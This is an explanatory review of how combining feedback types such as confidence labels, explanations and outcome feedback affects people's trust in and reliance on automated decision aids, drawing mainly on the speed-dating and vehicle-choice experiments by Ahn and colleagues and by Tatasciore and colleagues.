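# Combining kinds of feedback in human-automation interaction: effects on trust and reliance

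## Kinds of feedback, and how trust and reliance are measured

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a job for them. Much of it concerns automated aids, which give a person advice, an alarm or a prediction but leave the decision to them. An aid can be a fixed formula, a warning light in a cockpit, a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, or a chatbot. Feedback here means information the aid gives its user. The aid can display its confidence level, show how it reached its advice, report afterwards whether the decision succeeded, or reveal the correct answer.

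A designer can supply several of these kinds of feedback at once. It is harder to say whether the combination does more than its parts, because researchers have mostly studied the parts separately. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) found few earlier experiments that compared explanations with feedback on performance, and little information on whether the two interact. The answer also depends on what counts as doing more, since a combination might raise people's trust without changing their behaviour, or change their behaviour without improving their decisions.

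### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person believes or feels about how dependable the aid is, and reliance is what they do with its advice, such as following it, adjusting towards it or ignoring it. The distinction owes much to Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which researchers still cite for its definitions. Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place it in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a pilot may have read that an autopilot seldom fails (a belief), feel comfortable with it (trust), mean to use it on the next approach (an intention) and then switch it on (reliance).

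Other factors can affect each link between trust, intention and behaviour. Whether trust leads to an intention to rely on automation also depends on the person's workload, the effort of engaging the automation, the risk they perceive and, above all, their confidence in themselves. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. An intention to rely may also not lead to reliance, for example when an operator who trusts the automation runs out of time to set it up. Conversely, someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate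 Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure trust and reliance.

Reliance also affects trust. A person who distrusts an aid doesn't use it, sees little of what it can do, and so has no reason to trust it more. Lee and See note that this cycle is hardest to break with automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because operators can watch it work only by handing over control. An aid that only gives advice is easier to observe, provided the user learns the outcomes.

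In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

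In experiments on advice, researchers count misuse and disuse case by case. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the aid when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Trusting the aid more, or less, in every case cannot produce this. If an aid is right in 75 cases out of 100, accepting all its advice results in 25 cases of misuse, and rejecting all of it results in 75 cases of disuse. To reduce one error without increasing the other, a person needs some way to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

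### What each kind of feedback reveals, and when

The person receives confidence and process information with the advice, before deciding. Confidence is the aid's estimate of how likely its advice on that case is to be correct. Process information shows how or why the aid reached its advice, such as a chart of the factors that weighed most or a written argument. Papers also call process information explanation, interpretability or transparency.

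People receive outcome feedback and ground truth after they make a decision. Outcome feedback shows whether the decision succeeded. Ground truth is the correct answer or the true state of the case.

A confidence figure can change the decision a person is making, but a correct answer shown after the person has committed can only affect later decisions, by teaching them something about the aid or the task. When an experiment combines process information with ground truth, people therefore have to connect the two mainly from memory. They have to notice that certain kinds of explanation tended to accompany wrong advice, and then apply that to a new case.

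Lee and See sort information about automation by whether it concerns performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). Process information fits their process category. Outcome feedback and ground truth are evidence of performance, and confidence is a forecast of performance on one case.

Confidence is easy to mix up with accuracy. Stated accuracy is the share of past cases that the user has read or heard the aid got right. Observed accuracy is the share it got right during the user's own experience. Both describe many cases at once, whereas confidence varies from case to case. Tatasciore and colleagues built a task in which an aid recommended which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, and it was right in 75 of every 100 missions. For participants who saw confidence information, the aid appeared as "highly" confident in 50 of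 those missions and got 45 of them right. It appeared as "somewhat" confident in the other 50 and got 30 right. Training had explained that the labels meant 90% and 60%, so they were calibrated, meaning that the confidence matched how often the aid was right. A person who knew only the 75% would have had no reason to treat one mission differently from another.

Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. An aid that displayed 75% confidence on every mission would also have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped people find the errors. Lee and See use "calibration" differently, to mean how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do.

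### The verdict and the answer

Outcome feedback and ground truth seem similar, and in some tasks they are the same, depending on the number of options.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D. The aid recommends B, the person picks C, and the screen shows "wrong". The person now knows that C was a mistake but not whether the aid was right, because the answer could be A, B or D. Suppose also that the aid is right 70% of the time, its errors fall evenly on the other three options, and the person's pick carries no information of its own. Before the feedback, B had a 70% chance of being correct and each other option had 10%. Ruling out C raises B to 70/90, or about 78%. Ground truth ("the answer was B") would have shown that the aid was right. If B and C were the only options, "wrong" would have shown this too, because only B would remain.

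In a task with more than two options, a bare verdict on the person's answer leaves it unclear whether the aid was right only when the person overrides the aid and fails. If the person followed the aid, the verdict applies to both of them, and if the person overrode it and succeeded, the aid was wrong. The aid was therefore wrong in every override that the verdict settles, but it was probably right in the unsettled ones, given the numbers above. Someone who counts only the cases they are certain about will end up with too low an opinion of the aid.

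Computer scientists study the same gap in learning algorithms, where they call the bare verdict "bandit feedback". Van der Hoeven, Fusco and Cesa-Bianchi (2021) explain in *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification* that when there are more than two classes, a learner that makes a mistake cannot work out the true label from the verdict. They add that the decision itself sometimes determines whether any feedback arrives. This applies to people too. When a filter wrongly puts an email in the spam folder, the recipient never looks at it and so never reports the mistake. Ground truth can also be expensive or impossible to get. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026), a theoretical paper on how many examples such a learner needs, observes that people can answer "Is this an image of a horse?" much faster than they can choose the right label from a long list. In a drug trial,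 each attempt reveals only whether the drug given helped that patient.

Extra information does not always help human learners. In *Dual learning systems in talker identification*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 79 Mandarin speakers to recognise voices, four at a time. After a mistake, half saw only "Incorrect", while the rest also saw the answer ("Incorrect, it's talker 2"). Late in training, the group that saw only "Incorrect" identified the voices faster, particularly when the language was English rather than their own. The researchers propose that giving the answer encourages people to form and test explicit rules, whereas giving only a verdict favours habit-like learning by association. The listeners had no aid advising them, so the experiment bears on how people learn a task and only indirectly on how they learn about an adviser.

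Authors use the phrase "outcome feedback" for both things. Ahn and colleagues define it as showing the actual outcome after the fact, which is ground truth in the terms used here. Their participants estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely two people who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, and then saw whether the couple had gone on one. The label on an experimental condition is therefore a poor guide to the kind of feedback given. Readers also need to know what appeared on the screen and how many options the task had.

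### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Tatasciore and colleagues asked participants to rate six statements about the aid from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) after each block of 100 missions. Because such ratings reflect an overall impression of the aid, they cannot show whether a person accepted the right pieces of advice. Raees and Papangelis similarly caution that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

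The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the aid's advice. Its weakness is that it also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice. Many experiments therefore have people decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of procedure. It lets researchers calculate a switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the aid's answer. Suppose a person judges 20 cases, initially agrees with the aid on 12, and switches to its answer on 2 of the other 8. The agreement rate is 14/20, or 70%, which looks like heavy reliance, but the switch rate is 2/8, or 25%.

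When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved. This is the weight of advice, which Ahn and colleagues compute as

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − aid's estimate)

If someone first puts the chance of a second date at 30%, sees the aid's estimate of 70% and settles on 60%, their weight of advice is (30 − 60)/(30 − 70), or 0.75, because they moved three quarters of the way to the aid's estimate. A value of 0 means that the person did not move, and 1 means that they adopted the aid's estimate. The value is negative if they move away from the advice (−0.25 for a final estimate of 20%) and above 1 if they move past it (1.25 for 80%). The fraction becomes unstable when the person's first estimate is close to the aid's, so Ahn and colleagues discarded cases in which the two differed by less than 15 percentage points.

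Ahn and colleagues call weight of advice "behavioral trust", and they call values above 1 "overtrust" and values below 0 "undertrust". By the definitions above, however, it measures reliance. They chose it partly because it does not depend on whether the advice was correct, so the aid's accuracy would not affect the figure. A rise in weight of advice is therefore not in itself an improvement.

Appropriate reliance calls for separate scores on good and bad advice. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of incorrect advice that they reject. Disuse lowers the hit rate and misuse lowers the correct-rejection rate. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise, turns the pair into two other quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person distinguishes correct advice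 from incorrect. Bias, written c, is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate (the share of incorrect advice that the person accepts, or 1 minus the correct-rejection rate), the formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts bad advice as readily as good. The person leans towards accepting advice if c is negative and towards rejecting it if c is positive.

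In one of the conditions that Tatasciore and colleagues ran, the average hit rate was 85% and the average correct-rejection rate 72%, so F was 28%. The formulas give a d′ of about 1.62 and a c of about −0.23: fair discrimination, with some leaning towards the aid. (The paper's own average d′ is 1.79, because an average of each person's score is not the score of the average person.)

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern in *Beyond AI advice*. They pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions, and looked only at cases where the person's own judgement conflicted with the aid's. People adopted the advice in 34% of conflicts where it was correct, and kept their own correct choice in 80% of conflicts where the advice was wrong. The same formulas give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63 for these rates, which means that people discriminated weakly between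 correct and wrong advice and had a marked tendency to reject it.

The studies differ in their tasks and in which decisions they count. Tatasciore and colleagues scored every mission, and their participants saw the advice from the start. With two options, anyone who works out the answer unaided will "accept" correct advice and "reject" incorrect advice without using it. A person who ignored the aid and was right 80% of the time would score a d′ of 1.68. Sensitivity measured in this way mixes skill at judging the advice with skill at the task. Counting only cases where a person's initial answer conflicts with the advice removes most of these coincidental matches, but it requires asking for an initial answer, to which people may then feel attached. Raees and Papangelis find the same restriction in two measures that became common after 2023, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In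 a two-option task, these correspond to the 34% and the 80% in Berger's data.

The accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 of the 22 reviewed studies report, is the result that matters in practice, but it reveals little about how people reached those decisions. In the model that Berger and colleagues use, suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, the aid is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person adopts the aid's answer in 34% of the cases where only the aid is right, and keeps their own in 80% of the cases where only they are right, the final decisions are right about 75% of the time. If the same person accepted all the aid's answers, accuracy would rise to 80% while sensitivity fell to zero. Feedback that pushes people towards a good aid can therefore look like a success on accuracy, but it will do damage as soon as the aid gets worse.

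### Main effects and interactions

To test the effect of combining two kinds of feedback, A and B, an experiment needs four conditions: neither, A alone, B alone, and both. The main effect of A is the change it causes, averaged over the conditions with and without B. The interaction is how much A's effect changes depending on whether B is present.

Suppose people agree with an aid 60% of the time when they get neither, 70% with A and 66% with B. On its own, A is worth 10 points and B is worth 6. Three possible results for the group that gets both are:

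| Agreement with both | Effect of A when B is present | Main effect of A | Interaction | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 10 points | 10 points | 0 | The effects add |
| 71% | 5 points | 7.5 points | −5 points | They overlap |
| 84% | 18 points | 14 points | +8 points | They reinforce each other |

A combination can beat each of its parts and still show no interaction, as in the 76% row. In the 71% row, both kinds of feedback work and have positive main effects, but adding B to A would gain only one point.

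The combined effect of two kinds of feedback could plausibly be smaller or larger than the sum of their separate effects. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people given both confidence and process information may attend to whichever is enough to predict the aid's errors and neglect the other, so the effects would overlap. Alternatively, a display of low confidence may prompt people to study the aid's reasoning when it is most likely to be faulty, so the two would reinforce each other. Overlap can also be an artefact of the scale. If agreement is already at 95%, the two effects together cannot raise it by more than 5 points. An interaction also usually takes a larger sample to detect than a main effect does, so a result of "no significant interaction" does not show that the effects add.

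An interaction can appear on one measure and not on another. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff et al., 2023) varied how often an aid was right and how much of its reasoning it displayed. When the display was moderately detailed, people accepted less of the correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. When the display was fully detailed, the aid's reliability made no significant difference to this hit rate, so the added detail in effect protected the less reliable aid from disuse. The correct-rejection rate, which is how often people rejected incorrect advice, showed no significant interaction, so there was no comparable sign that the detail protected against misuse.

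## Explanations combined with the true outcome: predicting second dates

Ahn and colleagues tested whether explanations and the true outcome have more effect together than apart. They ran their second-date task twice, first with 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and then with 711 recruited through Prolific. In each experiment, people got no explanation, a global one or a local one, and either saw the true outcome or did not, which made six groups. People who saw outcomes relied more on the aid. Explanations had no robust effect, and the researchers detected no interaction between explanations and outcomes. The extra reliance did little to improve accuracy.

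### The task and the prediction

Participants all judged the same twelve couples, the first two for practice. A profile gave each partner's age, race and ratings for qualities such as attractiveness, sincerity and ambition. In the first phase, participants estimated the chance of a second date. In the second phase, they saw the aid's estimate and could revise their own.

The researchers trained the aid, a statistical model, on records of real speed dates. Only 1,040 of the 5,862 meetings led to a second date, so a model could have done well by always predicting failure. To prevent this, the researchers discarded unsuccessful meetings at random until the two outcomes were equally common. The model was then right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

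The global explanation listed how heavily the model weighed each factor across all its predictions, for example 12% for the woman's attractiveness and 2% for her age. The local explanation varied by couple, showing how much each factor had raised or lowered the estimate for the couple on the screen. The global explanation was the same for every couple, so it could not help anyone pick out the cases where the aid was likely to be wrong.

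In the first experiment, people in the outcome groups saw the true outcome alongside their own estimate, the aid's estimate, and a score for each. For example, someone who had put a successful couple at 51% scored 0.76, while the aid, at 72%, scored 0.92. The first experiment therefore combined the true outcome with a running comparison between the person and the aid, while the second showed only the outcome.

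In March 2020, before collecting data, Ahn and colleagues preregistered the prediction that explanations and outcomes would each increase reliance. Because the aid was better at the task than most people, they expected accuracy to rise too. They also expected the effects of explanations and outcomes on reliance to overlap, so that seeing outcomes would increase reliance most among people who had no explanation.

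### Effects on reliance

The researchers measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the aid's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. They had planned to discard cases in which the person's first estimate was within 5 percentage points of the aid's, but later raised this cut-off to 15 points because participants found small adjustments hard to make on the slider. The change matters because their breakdown of errors covers 9,422 judgements, about 62% of the 15,110 that 1,511 people would make in ten rounds. They reached the same conclusions with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 points.

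The table gives 95% confidence intervals for both experiments together. The unit is the standard deviation of weight of advice among people judging the same couple.

| Effect on weight of advice | 5-point cut-off (as planned) | 10-point cut-off | 20-point cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 0.120 to 0.267 | 0.138 to 0.335 | 0.185 to 0.419 |
| Global explanation | −0.020 to 0.126 | −0.026 to 0.170 | 0.001 to 0.235 |
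| Local explanation | 0.003 to 0.149 | −0.019 to 0.176 | 0.032 to 0.264 |
| Interaction, outcome and global | −0.110 to 0.097 | −0.167 to 0.110 | −0.179 to 0.152 |
| Interaction, outcome and local | −0.188 to 0.018 | −0.151 to 0.127 | −0.224 to 0.105 |

Seeing outcomes increased reliance at every cut-off, with interval midpoints between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. It also increased reliance in each experiment separately, with intervals at the planned cut-off of 0.127 to 0.327 in the first and 0.034 to 0.276 in the second. The second experiment had no scoreboard, so people did not need an explicit comparison with the aid to start relying on it more.

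The explanations probably had a small effect. Three of their six intervals lie entirely above zero and the other three mostly above it, but neither kind of explanation had a significant effect in either experiment alone. Confusion is unlikely to be why the effect was small. When people were asked afterwards how easy the aid was to understand, their average rating was above 4 out of 5 in eleven of the twelve groups.

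The first three rows of the table show the effect of each kind of feedback alone, not main effects as defined earlier. The interaction rows show how much that effect changed when people had both kinds. The preregistered model compares conditions using indicator variables, so its figure for the outcome is the effect among people who had no explanation. The widths of the intervals fit this reading. The intervals for the interactions are about 1.4 times as wide as those for the outcome, as expected if the outcome figure is a difference between two groups and the interaction figure is a difference between two such differences.

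### Why more reliance bought so little accuracy

Final estimates were closer to the true outcome than first estimates in every group, because the aid was more accurate than the participants on average. The next table shows how much the error fell. Error is the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the couple had a second date and 0% if they did not.

| Explanation | Fall in error, outcome hidden | Fall in error, outcome shown | Difference |
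|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% | 3.9 points |
| Global | 17.0% | 22.1% | 5.1 points |
| Local | 15.8% | 21.4% | 5.6 points |

Seeing outcomes had a statistically clear benefit only in the first experiment, where the interval for the reduction in error was 0.058 to 0.265 standard deviations. In the second experiment, the interval ran from a reduction of 0.169 to an increase of 0.063. Neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on error in either experiment.

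Seeing the true outcome changed how far people moved their estimates more than it changed whose judgement they backed. Among those who had no explanation, 73% of revisions reduced the error when the outcome was hidden and 71% when it was visible. The share was between 70% and 73% in all six groups. But showing the outcome made the revisions' effects larger, both good and bad. In the groups without explanations, the average improvement among estimates that got better rose from 30.7% to 43.3%, and the average deterioration among those that got worse rose from 62.3% to 71.7%. This looks like a change in bias, with little sign of greater sensitivity.

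Some of the larger movements overshot the aid's estimate, which happened in 21.34% of cases with outcomes and 8.48% without them. People given outcomes also moved away from the estimate more often, in 6.57% of cases compared with 3.17%. Together, these two responses made up more than a quarter of cases in the outcome groups.

Research on advice has mostly dealt with the opposite problem, people moving too little towards the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, and 48% when the adviser seemed good. The meta-analysis treats weight of advice as a scale from 0 to 1, so it cannot measure how far people overshoot the advice or move away from it.

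Suppose someone starts at 40%, sees the aid's estimate of 70% and answers 95%. Their weight of advice is 1.83, so they add more to the group's average than a person who adopts the aid's estimate exactly. Whether the overshoot also makes them less accurate depends on how one measures error. If the aid's 70% is calibrated, the expected errors are:

| Final answer | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
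|---|---|---|
| 70% (adopts the advice) | 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21 |
| 95% (overshoots) | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32 | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27 |

The main analysis used absolute error, which falls on average when people give overly extreme answers that are usually right. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from more extreme answers and not from better judgement. Overly extreme answers increase squared error, because the rare large misses count for much more.

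In the researchers' own checks, the benefit of seeing outcomes depended on how they measured error. When they squared the errors, the benefit disappeared in the combined data (−0.087 to 0.078 standard deviations). When they took square roots, which reduces the influence of large misses, the benefit was larger than in the main analysis. Ahn and colleagues attribute the difference to more extreme predictions. Squared error also determined participants' bonuses, so those who saw outcomes did not earn detectably more, although they relied more on the aid.

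The researchers preregistered the area under the ROC curve as their main measure, but switched to absolute error because ten couples per person are too few to calculate the area reliably. The area is the chance that a person gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen couple who had a second date than to one who did not. It measures how well someone tells the couples apart, regardless of how high or low their estimates are overall. The results on this measure were erratic. Seeing outcomes improved the score in the first experiment, seemed, if anything, to lower it in the second, and made no detectable difference overall.

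A third change was to the weight-of-advice formula. The preregistered version ignored whether a person moved toward or away from the advice, so moving away would have counted as reliance.

### After following the aid into a mistake

Seeing outcomes also let people react to individual failures. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues looked at cases where a person's first estimate was better than the aid's but the person moved towards the aid anyway. After such a case, people who saw outcomes relied less on the aid when judging the next couple (an effect of −0.298 to −0.086), and their next estimate was also less accurate. People who did not see outcomes did not reduce their reliance in this way, as expected, because they could not know that the advice had hurt them.

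Otherwise, in the outcome groups, greater reliance on one case was associated with greater reliance on the next. The researchers interpret this as trust building over time, but this association does not by itself show that average reliance increased.

Relying less on the aid after one bad result is understandable but often a mistake in this task. Even with perfectly calibrated estimates, three in ten dates given a 70% chance of success will fail. One failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the aid will be right about the next couple, and people who rely less on an aid that judges better than they do will usually do worse. This reaction may have cancelled some of the benefit of learning that the aid was good overall.

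### Whether the effects add

Ahn and colleagues did not find the predicted overlap, reporting no interaction between explanations and outcomes for reliance or accuracy. However, their results do not rule out a large interaction for reliance. In the second experiment, with the planned cut-off, seeing outcomes increased reliance by about 0.16 standard deviations, and the interval for the interaction between outcomes and local explanations ran from −0.292 to 0.046. An interaction of −0.16, which is well inside that interval, would mean that local explanations cancelled the effect of outcomes entirely.

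Combining the experiments narrows the range but does not settle whether global explanations change the effect of outcomes. At the 10-point cut-off, the outcome effect was about 0.24 and its interaction with global explanations lay between −0.167 and 0.110, so explanations could have removed two thirds of the outcome effect or increased it by nearly half. Judging by the width of that interval, the two experiments together had a four-in-five chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.20 standard deviations. That is over 80% of the outcome effect, so a moderate overlap would probably have gone unnoticed.

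The estimated effect of adding an explanation to the outcome also depends on the cut-off. At 5 points, the midpoints of the intervals add up to an increase in reliance of 0.19 for outcomes alone and 0.18 for outcomes with local explanations, so the explanation added nothing. At 20 points, the increases are 0.30 and 0.39. The experiments do not establish whether adding an explanation would increase reliance further when people already see the outcome.

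The average gains in accuracy lean against an overlap between the benefits of explanations and outcomes. Outcomes reduced error by a further 3.9 points for people without explanations, and by 5.1 and 5.6 points for those who had them. The differences between these reductions are far too small to be reliable in this sample, but they point the same way as a larger body of data. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people and aids working together with whichever did better alone. When people had explanations but never saw outcomes, the pair did worse than the better of the two by about 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both, the pair did better by about 0.30, although the interval around that estimate included zero. In studies without explanations, outcomes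 made no clear difference.

This is close to the reverse of the preregistered prediction, though the prediction concerned reliance and the re-analysis concerns performance. The reason may be that seeing outcomes lets people learn which explanations to believe. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the 74 studies supplied results for people who had both explanations and outcomes, and none assigned people at random to see outcomes or not, so the studies may have differed in other ways. The speed-dating experiments did randomise, but they gave people little opportunity to learn this way. An aid that is right 79% of the time makes about two mistakes in ten cases, which is hardly enough for anyone to notice what the explanations of its mistakes have in common.

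### Explanations that arrive after the answer

Ahn's groups saw the explanation together with the aid's estimate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed them separately. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with a missing panel to work out. The students answered alone, again after seeing the aid's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the aid. Each time, they rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 5. They did not see the correct answer at any of the three stages.

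| Stage | Accuracy | Students' confidence in their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the aid's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The aid's answer improved students' accuracy but did not raise their confidence. The explanation then made them more confident, with no further gain in accuracy. The explanations also did not help students catch the aid's errors. When student and aid had first disagreed and the aid was wrong, students were right 33.67% of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

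Cohen and colleagues treat the absence of an accuracy gain cautiously because the sample was small and they did not calculate in advance how many people they needed. The explanation always came last, and no group had a third attempt without one, so some of the rise in confidence might have come from looking at the puzzle again. Still, the result gives a reason to pair explanations with outcomes, because a student who feels surer but never learns the answer has no way of discovering that the feeling was unfounded.

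Explanations can help much more than this. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an aid that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also read its reasoning got 72.5%. The students who read the reasoning followed more of the correct advice (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the errors (47.5% against 27.5%), both of which appropriate reliance requires.

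The difference may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. Someone can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself and find the faulty step. A speed-dating participant had no comparable way to test whether a woman's attractiveness deserves a weight of 12%, so the weak effect of Ahn's explanations may not extend to explanations that people can verify. But even with the written reasoning, the law-test students missed more than half of the aid's errors. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also suggest that people need to see correct answers before they can adjust to how reliable a chatbot's advice is.

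## Reasoning combined with confidence: choosing vehicles and pricing cars

When an aid shows its reasoning and confidence together, users can let one guide how they treat the other. In the vehicle task described earlier, Tatasciore and colleagues tested a brief and a full display of the aid's reasoning, each with and without confidence labels. People used the advice more accurately with the full display. The labels changed which advice people accepted but brought no net benefit, and they did not detectably change how much the full display helped.

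### Attention or redundancy

Tatasciore and colleagues considered whether confidence labels and reasoning would reinforce each other or overlap. The attention prediction is that they reinforce each other. It is based on theories that operators look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. A low-confidence label should therefore lead people to check the aid's reasoning when checking is most useful. This works only if the display contains enough to check, so the full display should help people more if they see labels. On low-confidence missions, it should help them reject more bad advice and accept more good advice, because checking can confirm sound advice as well as expose mistakes. The researchers also thought the full display might keep people from accepting a mistake merely because it was labeled high confidence.

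The redundancy prediction is that the two kinds of feedback overlap. If people use whichever one is enough to predict the aid's mistakes, the full display will have a smaller effect on those who see labels.

### Choosing vehicles

The participants, 131 students, each completed 200 missions. On each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each factor had a percentage weight that changed between missions, and conditions such as rain along the route could alter the figures.

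The brief display showed how heavily the aid weighed travel time, fuel and detectability. The full display also showed which vehicle the aid scored better on each factor, with bar charts of the scores and symbols for the conditions included in the calculation. Whenever the aid recommended the wrong vehicle, it had missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. Someone with the full display could find the mistake by comparing the charts with the map. For example, the map might show rain on a route when the chart had no rain symbol above the bar. The researchers also planted harmless mistakes in 10% of the missions with correct advice, so that people could not just reject the advice whenever they found a mistake.

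Every participant completed 100 missions with each display. Of the participants, 67 saw labels showing how confident the aid was and 64 did not. The aid was right 90% of the time when it was "highly" confident and 60% of the time when it was "somewhat" confident. After every mission, participants learned whether they and the aid had been right, so the experiment measures what reasoning and confidence add for people who also see the correct answer.

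| Measure | Brief display, no labels | Full display, no labels | Brief display, labels | Full display, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c; negative means towards accepting) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
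| Workload, 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

### What the full display changed

Tatasciore and colleagues measured effects by partial eta squared, the share of variation in a measure that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. They treated 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large. The full display had large effects on how much correct advice people accepted (0.34) and on sensitivity (0.16), and roughly medium effects on decision time (0.09), workload (0.07) and trust (0.05).

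The full display had no detectable effect on how much incorrect advice people rejected, even though it contained evidence of the aid's mistakes and the brief display did not. People seem to have used the extra detail mainly to confirm good advice. They were also more inclined to accept advice in general (an effect of 0.18). Tatasciore and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier experiments, and suggest that people do not always examine a detailed display closely enough to check the advice.

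The rates in the table imply that people chose the right vehicle on about 82% to 83% of missions with the brief display and 86.5% with the full one. They had averaged 83% in 20 practice missions without the aid. The comparison is rough, since the practice came first and was short, but it suggests that advice with little reasoning barely helped people who were already more accurate than the aid.

### What the labels changed

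People who saw labels accepted 89% of correct advice and rejected 72% of incorrect advice, compared with 88% and 73% for people who did not. Still, those who saw the labels took them into account, since their decisions differed clearly between the two levels of confidence.

| Among people who saw labels | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
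| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

When the confidence label was low, people rejected more of both the bad and the good advice. Their bias shifted (a very large effect, 0.47), while their sensitivity stayed about the same. High and low labels were equally common, so the shifts largely cancelled out over the whole session.

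The labels were also of little use in this task. Even "somewhat" confident advice was right more often than wrong, so someone with no idea which vehicle was better should have followed all the advice, whatever its label. Rejecting the "somewhat" confident advice would have lowered that person's accuracy from 75% to 65%.

Labels could help only people with some judgement of their own. Suppose someone is right 83% of the time alone, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. Without labels, they do best by always keeping their own answer, because the aid is right only 75% of the time. With labels, they do best by taking the aid's answer when it is "highly" confident and keeping their own when it is "somewhat" confident. They would then be right (83% + 90%)/2, or 86.5% of the time, so the labels could gain them at most 3.5 points.

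The experiment also measured the effect of labels less precisely than the effect of displays, because each participant used both displays but worked either with or without labels. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.3 for the labels' effect on d′. The full display raised d′ by 0.34, so labels could have helped nearly as much without the experiment detecting it.

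Labels may matter more to people who are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where graded alarms ("OK", "potentially too high", "too high") worked better than simple ones, participants had a second task to do at the same time.

### What became of the two predictions

The attention prediction was that the full display would raise sensitivity most among people who saw labels, but it raised d′ by 0.30 for them and by 0.39 for everyone else. On the "somewhat" confident missions, where checking should have helped most, people rejected 74% of incorrect advice with the brief display and 75% with the full one. The full display was also hoped to protect against overconfident mistakes. Rejections of incorrect "highly" confident advice rose from 62% to 67%, but this difference was well within chance.

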